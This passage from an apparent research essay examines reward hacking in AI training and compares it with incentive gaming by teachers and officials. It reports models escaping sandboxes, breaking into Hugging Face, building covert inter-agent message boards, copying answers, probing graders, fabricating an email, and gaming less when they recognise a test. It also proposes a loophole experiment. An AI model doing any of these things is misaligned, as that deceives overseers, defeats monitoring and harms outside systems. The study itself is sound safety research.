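Rollbacks therefore provide no evidence about whether gaming fades. The model that resumed training in February had not unlearned anything.

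Mythos Preview still gamed some of its training tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across its training. In about 0.05 per cent of episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut the task, and in about 0.01 per cent of episodes it succeeded. Even these low rates would mean about 5,000 attempts and 1,000 successes in a run of ten million episodes, and training might reinforce each success.

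### A month without changes

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their files, tools and graders) faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and a backlog built up. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking.

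In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs.

Models may have been gaming fewer than a tenth of their tasks, because the flags also covered tasks that were broken or wrongly configured, and models may never have found some of the loopholes. But the count probably missed some flawed environments. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept those environments in training for longer.

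Anthropic suspects that this quality control prevented worse behaviour. Its best evidence is the reward-seeking model it trained on 80 environments, but all 80 were flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if only 10 per cent of its training environments were flawed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related gaming then appeared in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future runs, but this model had already learned from them.

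### OpenAI's research model

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI reviewed the model's training to look for the origins of this behaviour.

In May, some agents in training received tasks they couldn't finish because a file was out of reach. One left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. Some agents also gained unauthorized internet access through the service.

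OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it exactly and earned the reward. OpenAI doesn't date this example, so it may not come from May. Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model, and probing of systems outside the task became more common in at least one of them. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

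Better detection probably doesn't explain these increases, since OpenAI reviewed early and late transcripts together after the incident, presumably with the same methods. However, the graph for probing covers only part of one run, and OpenAI chose what to show after it knew the outcome.

OpenAI shut down the message board on 5 July, after agents in cybersecurity tests had overloaded the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents running the research model had found another way to leave each other messages. This is a clear case of displacement, and it happened quickly, but the model had probably received no training in between that could have made it less inclined to leave messages.

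The link between the training in May and what happened in July is plausible but fairly weak. The research model was in training while the first message board existed, and it built another one in July. OpenAI thinks reinforcement during training "likely" made the idea more evident to the agents, and calls the July behaviour "consistent with" the trend in training. But OpenAI didn't train a copy of the model without the message board. The first agents in May also came up with the idea without finding an existing board, so the July agents might have done the same.

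The July test gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Gaming was also most common where honest attempts usually fail in earlier, small training experiments. The instructions also mattered. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

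OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, but the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research gave a different account of their motive. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the groups found the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honestly earned. If that's right, the agents were paying close attention to their grader and not just repeating a trick from training.

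OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't check the link to training in May. Forlini also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. That's a serious omission, given how much the instructions changed the result.

### Gaming rates from one model to the next

Companies publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with most new models. Anthropic's cards repeat some of the same gaming tests year after year, so they are the closest thing to a time series. The table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The first test uses coding tasks that earlier models often gamed. The second uses tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so a model must give up or cheat.

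| Model | Released | Tasks that earlier models gamed | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0% | 50% | 23% |

On the first test, gaming has almost disappeared. But Anthropic picked those tasks from its own training distribution, so the models may have learned not to game tasks of that kind. The impossible tasks are less like the training data, and gaming rates on them show no steady trend.

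The differences are also small for a test of this size. The rates on the impossible tasks all look like counts out of 40: 23 per cent would be 9, and 55 per cent would be 22. If so, without the instruction, Opus 4.6 gamed only two fewer tasks than Opus 4.5. With 40 attempts, chance alone would typically move a rate near 50 per cent by about 8 percentage points.

Anthropic repeated the test in April 2026 for Mythos Preview, which gamed 37.5 per cent of the tasks without the instruction and 20 per cent with it. Anthropic reports that both rates were lower than for any of its earlier models. In the same round of testing, Opus 4.6 gamed 45 per cent without the instruction and 37.5 per cent with it, compared with 50 and 23 per cent two months earlier. The model hadn't changed, so the differences must come from chance or from details of the test. Rates from different system cards are hard to compare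 even when the test has the same name.

Mistakes add to this problem. Anthropic (2025) published wrong figures for the impossible tasks in its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. It published the correct figures that August in a supplement for a later model, and fixed the original card in September.

New tests can reveal gaming that old ones miss. In February, Anthropic introduced a test that gives a model an impossible task on a computer it operates through the screen. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one and sent it. It used workarounds like this more often than earlier models did, even when the instructions discouraged them. However, it was slightly less likely to take the blatant shortcuts that the testers had planted. Mythos Preview did better in April, but on an updated version of the test.

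Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. But Anthropic had spent the spring removing loopholes from those environments, so a model as willing to cheat as its predecessors would have succeeded less often.

By contrast, the coding-tool company Cursor concluded from its own test that gaming was far more common in newer models than in older ones, though OpenAI's GPT models didn't show the same increase. Cursor ran models on standard coding benchmarks and then again under stricter conditions meant to block access to known fixes. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2 to 82.0 per cent, which suggests that about one in ten of its passes depended on that access. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that its own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on one of the benchmarks.

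Both trends may be real, because Anthropic's coding evaluations mainly check for answers written to fit the tests, while Cursor's checks for answers that a model found elsewhere. OpenAI writes that most of the cheating it now sees consists of finding answers on public websites or in version history. Models may have moved from one kind of gaming to the other as developers blocked the first. Newer models may also just be better at searching.

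### Models that recognise a test

The most recent results, from November 2026, are in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), for which an independent tester ran Anthropic's newest models through a set of tasks with planted loopholes. Claude Fable 5.2 gamed about 10 per cent of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, gamed about 30 per cent.

Then peralice took one environment that Fable 5.2 did game and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

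| Model | Gaming without the line | Gaming with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, but the newer one mostly stopped. On a real benchmark task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw, so peralice suspects that only its behaviour on recognisable traps has improved much. This is tentative, because the tests took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single environment. But it is what you would expect from a model that games less when a task looks like a test for gaming.

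Anthropic's own figures show a similar trend. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that researchers examined Mythos 5.2's internals for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape its choices. They found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, no one can correct the newest gaming rates for this effect.

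### Biased reasoning

A related fault, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, did become less common across the company's releases. A model with this fault interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. This can help the model continue with a method it would otherwise have reason to stop using, though it isn't gaming in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning when it kept reasoning that everything it saw was simulated, despite strong evidence against this.

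Anthropic compared its production models going back to the Claude 4 series and found that biased reasoning had generally declined. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates on a new test of it. Mythos 5 was an exception to the trend and did unusually badly on tests of this and related behaviours. In a simulation of one of the incidents, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the two newer models.

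Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning. It appeared in transcripts from RL but didn't become more common as training went on, so the environments probably weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it. This result is better evidence than the trend across releases, because it comes from a specific change to training, whereas a new model differs in many ways at once.

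Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors that companies use to detect misbehaviour. Some of Anthropic's new monitors read a model's written reasoning, and in a test they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### What companies find and what they publish

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three. It found a fourth, which dated from January, in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The incidents cluster in the summer of 2026 if they are counted by disclosure date, partly because that was when Anthropic started looking.

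Companies also choose what to include. Before Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1, it asked Mythos 5 to review the draft's alignment section and gave it access to many internal discussions. The review described the draft as accurate but included reservations about the choice of what to include. The draft described one incident that an outside tester had reported, but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and explained that it needed other organisations' permission to describe those two cases.

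## What evidence about people does and does not predict for AI

AI companies' records are short and have no comparison groups, so people often predict how models will respond to a new reward by reasoning from schools and workplaces. Anthropic, for example, opened its 2024 article on reward tampering with teachers who teach to the test and scientists who publish piles of weak papers to advance their careers. The argument behind such comparisons has three steps:

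1. Gaming in institutions follows the rewards and opportunities that people have at the time.
2. Training puts models under similar pressure.
3. So gaming by models should rise and fall with the training objective.

The first two steps could both be true and the third still false, if models respond to the pressure differently.

### Do people follow present rewards?

The evidence that gaming depends on opportunity is stronger than the evidence that it depends on reward. New York's teachers stopped inflating scores once teachers from other schools marked the papers. Cheating rose with the stakes in Chicago's weaker classrooms, but only the Kenyan trial comes close to showing that gaming falls when a reward ends. It can also be hard to tell which reward motivates people. New York's teachers, for example, responded to what their pupils stood to gain and ignored their own bonuses.

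Gaming can spread even when nobody responds to a reward. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* describes how this could happen in science. Universities hire people who publish a lot, careless methods produce more papers, and successful scientists pass their methods on. Research then gets worse even if no scientist changes how they work. *The natural selection of bad science*, the original paper on this idea, concludes that removing the incentives for poor methods would do more good than issuing guidelines.

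Suppose half of a field's laboratories are careless, and each careless laboratory founds twice as many new ones as a careful laboratory does. Over three generations, the careless share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9. If universities then stop counting papers, the share stays at 8/9, because careful laboratories still have no advantage. Removing the incentive stops the spread, but only a reward for careful work would reverse it. This process is more like RL than a calculating teacher is, and it doesn't support the claim that gaming falls when the reward is removed.

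### Are models under similar pressure?

The online essay *Models don't get reward* disputes the idea that a model can be given an incentive. It compares RL to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Likewise, reward determines how the training software changes the weights, but the model doesn't receive it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which examines AI through the law and economics of delegation, says that AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that incentive schemes for people rely on.

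This is right about how training works, but it doesn't establish what kind of model training produces. Evolution produced people who can plan even though it can't plan itself, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the argument that a simple training method could likewise produce a model that plans for reward. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested did adjust its behaviour to what it believed its grader wanted.

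Wang and Huang try to avoid the question by modelling only how an AI system behaves, not what happens inside it. They also argue that anyone who denies that models respond to evaluation must deny that alignment training works. But a model can respond to evaluation during training and stop responding to it afterwards.

That matters for how they measure $\lambda$, the strength of the reward's influence on behaviour. They propose to compare what a system does with and without evaluation. A model that overwrites test files out of habit would do so in both cases, so they would measure $\lambda$ as zero and predict no gaming.

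*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for building incentives into personal AI agents, states that an incentive affects an agent only if it enters the agent's decision problem, no matter how anyone describes the incentive. The second step therefore holds for models in training, but for a finished model it holds only if the model takes its current grader into account.

### What economists' theories can add

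Economists have long studied what happens when a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent with different interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggested that research on contracts that can't cover every situation could help explain why AI systems go wrong. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several kinds of AI scheming under other names. Liu and colleagues reverse the comparison and treat society's regulations as reward functions.

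Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems might game whatever standards people set, gain influence and eventually escape control. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that this doesn't fit economic research on agents who fail their principals. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's evidence depends on institutions that catch and punish abuse. The New York case supports Armstrong's point, because almost every group of schools there inflated scores until marking moved elsewhere.

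In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute and found that the economic models do little to resolve it. The models' results depend heavily on their assumptions. Nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't show how often an unforeseen trick does harm. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that economists could model this if it explained many failures.

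The historical record is more useful here than the models, because it includes officials whose staff surprised them, such as those at the US Department of Labor. But those officials and their staff were probably about equally clever. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking gets harder as AI models advance, and the record of schools and hospitals shows nothing similar.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) asks whether teaching to the test shares a mechanism with similar failures in machine learning or only resembles them. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a study of the Hugging Face incident, warns against assuming that people and AI agents share a psychology, since people may feel temptation where an agent just picks a useful shortcut.

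Predicting when gaming starts doesn't require people and AI systems to share a psychology, because any process that favours high scores will favour tricks that raise them. The differences between people and AI matter more for predicting whether gaming stops, because that depends on what keeps it going.

### Differences that matter after a change

People can act before a new rule takes effect. Chicago's schools began holding back more pupils in 1996, perhaps because they expected the promotion rule. A model's weights change only through updates, so training can't prepare it for a reward that nobody has applied yet. This should make models slower than people to start or stop gaming. A model that follows its grader is an exception, because reading about a change may be enough to alter its behavior.

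Ending a reward also weakens a habit less in a model than in a person. Suppose a developer keeps a coding task in training but gives every rollout a score of zero. Under GRPO, equal scores produce no update, so the habit stays. Training on other tasks might still erode it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reasoning a model never uses during training may atrophy, though this claim concerns the extra reasoning that a model with a hidden long-term goal would need. A released model with fixed weights no longer learns, so disuse can't erode its habits.

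Effort can discourage gaming in people but encourage it in models. The Kenyan teachers gave up their own time for exam preparation, so they had a reason to stop when the bonus ended. For a model, gaming is often less work, as when o3 copied a file of answers in two steps instead of solving the problem in eight. If the developer penalises long attempts, the penalty favours continued gaming even when gaming otherwise earns no more reward than honest work.

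Staff turnover removes some habits from schools. If a fifth of the teachers leave each year, only about a third of the original staff remain after five years, and in New York a department's unusual rate of inflation mostly disappeared when its teachers left. A copy of a released model, by contrast, has the same weights five years later, which also favours persistence until the developer retires the model. Its successor may lack the habit unless it learns from the same flawed tasks or from the old model's answers.

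Developers can also restore a checkpoint from before the gaming began, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A school can't restore its staff to how they were before a bonus was introduced, so developers can end gaming more completely than institutions can.

Training is also much faster. A teacher sees a state exam once a year, while Wu and Tang's models made 6,400 attempts before gaming took over at step 25. Models therefore have many more chances to find a rare trick. But developers can also respond faster. Baldo and colleagues' system could add a new penalty every five steps, whereas the Department of Labor was slow to correct its measures.

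### Likenesses in how gaming starts

When a measure stays the same, both people and models can learn what it rewards. New York's teachers could use past exams to work out what would be on the next one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a model that earned points for correct answers and separate points for certain features of its behaviour. At step 1302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy was falling, and the fall showed up only on held-out questions. Similarly, Kentucky's reading scores rose on the state test but not on NAEP.

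The parallel between people and AI is weaker for thresholds. Schools work hardest on pupils just below a pass mark. A programming task that gives a reward only when every test passes also has a threshold, because a program that fails one test gets the same reward as one that fails them all. But in Wong and colleagues' experiment, partial credit made little difference to when gaming started.

Both people and models game more when honest success is rare, as people did in Chicago's weak classrooms and models did on Wong and colleagues' hard programming problems. Anthropic has found that environments where models can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to its models' misbehaviour.

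In both people and AI, gaming also seems to shift to new forms after a reward is repaired. When the Department of Labor changed the measures for job-training managers, the managers found new ways to game them, and Liu and colleagues' model worked around one ban after another. *What Broke & Why* argues that changing the weights in a reward only moves the gaming elsewhere, and that the form of the reward has to change.

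The guide's solution is to reward the extra features only when the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the extra features earn up to 0.5. If the developer adds the two, a wrong answer with all the extra features earns 0.5, but under the guide's rule it earns nothing. This doesn't help when the loophole is in the check for correctness, as it is in Countdown-Code.

### Six predictions

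The table scores six predictions from the evidence about people against the evidence about AI.

| Prediction | Result for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming is most common where honest success is scarce, as in Chicago's weak classrooms | Supported | Models gamed hard programming problems more than easy ones |
| A bigger reward for the same score brings more gaming, as in Chicago after 1996 | Contradicted | Multiplying every reward has no effect under GRPO |
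| Blocking one trick leads to another, as in American job training | Supported | Liu and colleagues' model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of bans |
| News of a change alters behaviour before the change takes effect, as in Chicago's early rise in repeated years | Supported | A late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about its grader |
| Gaming fades soon after its reward ends, as in Kenya | Contradicted | Released models still game, although no score changes their weights |
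| A known trick returns faster than it first appeared, because people need to discover it only once | Untested | Nobody seems to have closed a loophole and then reopened it |

The contradiction about bigger rewards applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because giving one flawed signal more weight than the others can still increase gaming, as probably happened with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

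Liu and colleagues' method ranks the valid plans in each group and bases the reward largely on rank, rather than dividing by the standard deviation. Once a penalty has pushed a plan to the bottom of the ranking, doubling the penalty doesn't lower its rank any further. This may partly explain why penalties 20 times as large had so little effect.

A teacher whose bonus ends can notice and stop gaming the measure, whereas a released model may have no information about any change in rewards. So a difference in whether gaming fades doesn't show that models form stronger habits than teachers do.

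The first supported prediction depends little on the evidence about people, since it follows from the formula for the advantage in GRPO. The evidence on displacement is imperfect because Liu and colleagues' reward encouraged the model to keep searching. The evidence about people is also limited for the sixth prediction. British doctors resumed health checks at once when payment returned, but those checks were real work rather than gaming.

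### Opening, closing and reopening a loophole

Wang and Huang point out that AI agents allow exact tests of economic theories, because researchers can set the rewards and repeat the behaviour. An experiment with a single loophole could separate habit from grader-following and also measure relearning. Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code would suit it well, because each attempt gets both a proxy reward and a true reward. The experiment would have three phases:

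1. **Open.** Researchers train a model that can edit the checker until it games 90 per cent of its rollouts. If it never finds the trick, they can first show it a few examples.
2. **Close.** They mark the answers with a clean copy of the checker but still let the model edit its own copy. Editing now earns nothing but remains possible, so they can count how often the model tries. Training continues until attempts are rare.
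3. **Reopen.** They go back to marking with the model's copy and count the updates until it games half of its rollouts.

A fresh copy of the starting model, trained for just as many updates with the loophole closed throughout, gives a fairer comparison for the third phase than the first phase does. By the third phase, the model has had much more practice at the arithmetic game, and models that often succeed honestly are slower to start gaming. If the first model needed examples, the fresh copy should see them too. Researchers then open the loophole for both models.

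The two models should also try the trick equally often at that point, since a more common trick spreads faster. If the fresh copy almost never edits the checker, the second phase has to continue until the other model almost never does either.

The number of updates also matters because the length of training can affect how well a policy performs on a repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on rewards they had repaired. In a simulated blood-sugar task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used, while in a simulated pandemic longer training helped. Each version of the experiment would also need perhaps ten runs, because gaming starts at different times even when the training recipe is identical.

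Each time the marking changes, some models would get an accurate notice of how it now works, others would get unrelated text of the same length, and a third group would get a notice of a change that hasn't happened. The notice should only describe the marking, because a warning against cheating can affect behaviour by itself.

Putting the notice in the prompt may not work, since Højmark and colleagues found that some models suspect a trap. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* treats belief in developers' statements about scoring as a desirable trait that developers can't assume a model has. Training on invented documents is more reliable, as long as every group gets the same amount.

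Researchers would test the models right after the notice, before any training under the new reward. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because models in Roth and colleagues' Wordle sessions almost always cheated again after cheating once. The signs of a grader should also stay the same throughout. The model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* looked aligned in tests without a clear grader, so removing those signs could make gaming disappear even if the notice had no effect.

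| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Gaming drops right after a notice, even a false one | The model follows what it believes about its grader |
| Gaming drops only with further training, equally fast with and without a notice | The model repeats what it learned |
| A notice causes part of the drop and training causes the rest | The model does some of both |
| The model starts editing another file during the second phase | Closing the loophole displaced the gaming |
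| After reopening, the model returns to gaming sooner than the fresh copy takes it up | Some of the earlier learning survived, although the model had almost stopped trying the trick |
| Both models take equally long | The second phase undid the learning, as far as this loophole can show |

If gaming returns sooner in the model that had learned it before, developers should be more willing to restore an early checkpoint than to train a trick away. If the old reward flaw came back, a model that still retained the trick would leave them less time to notice.
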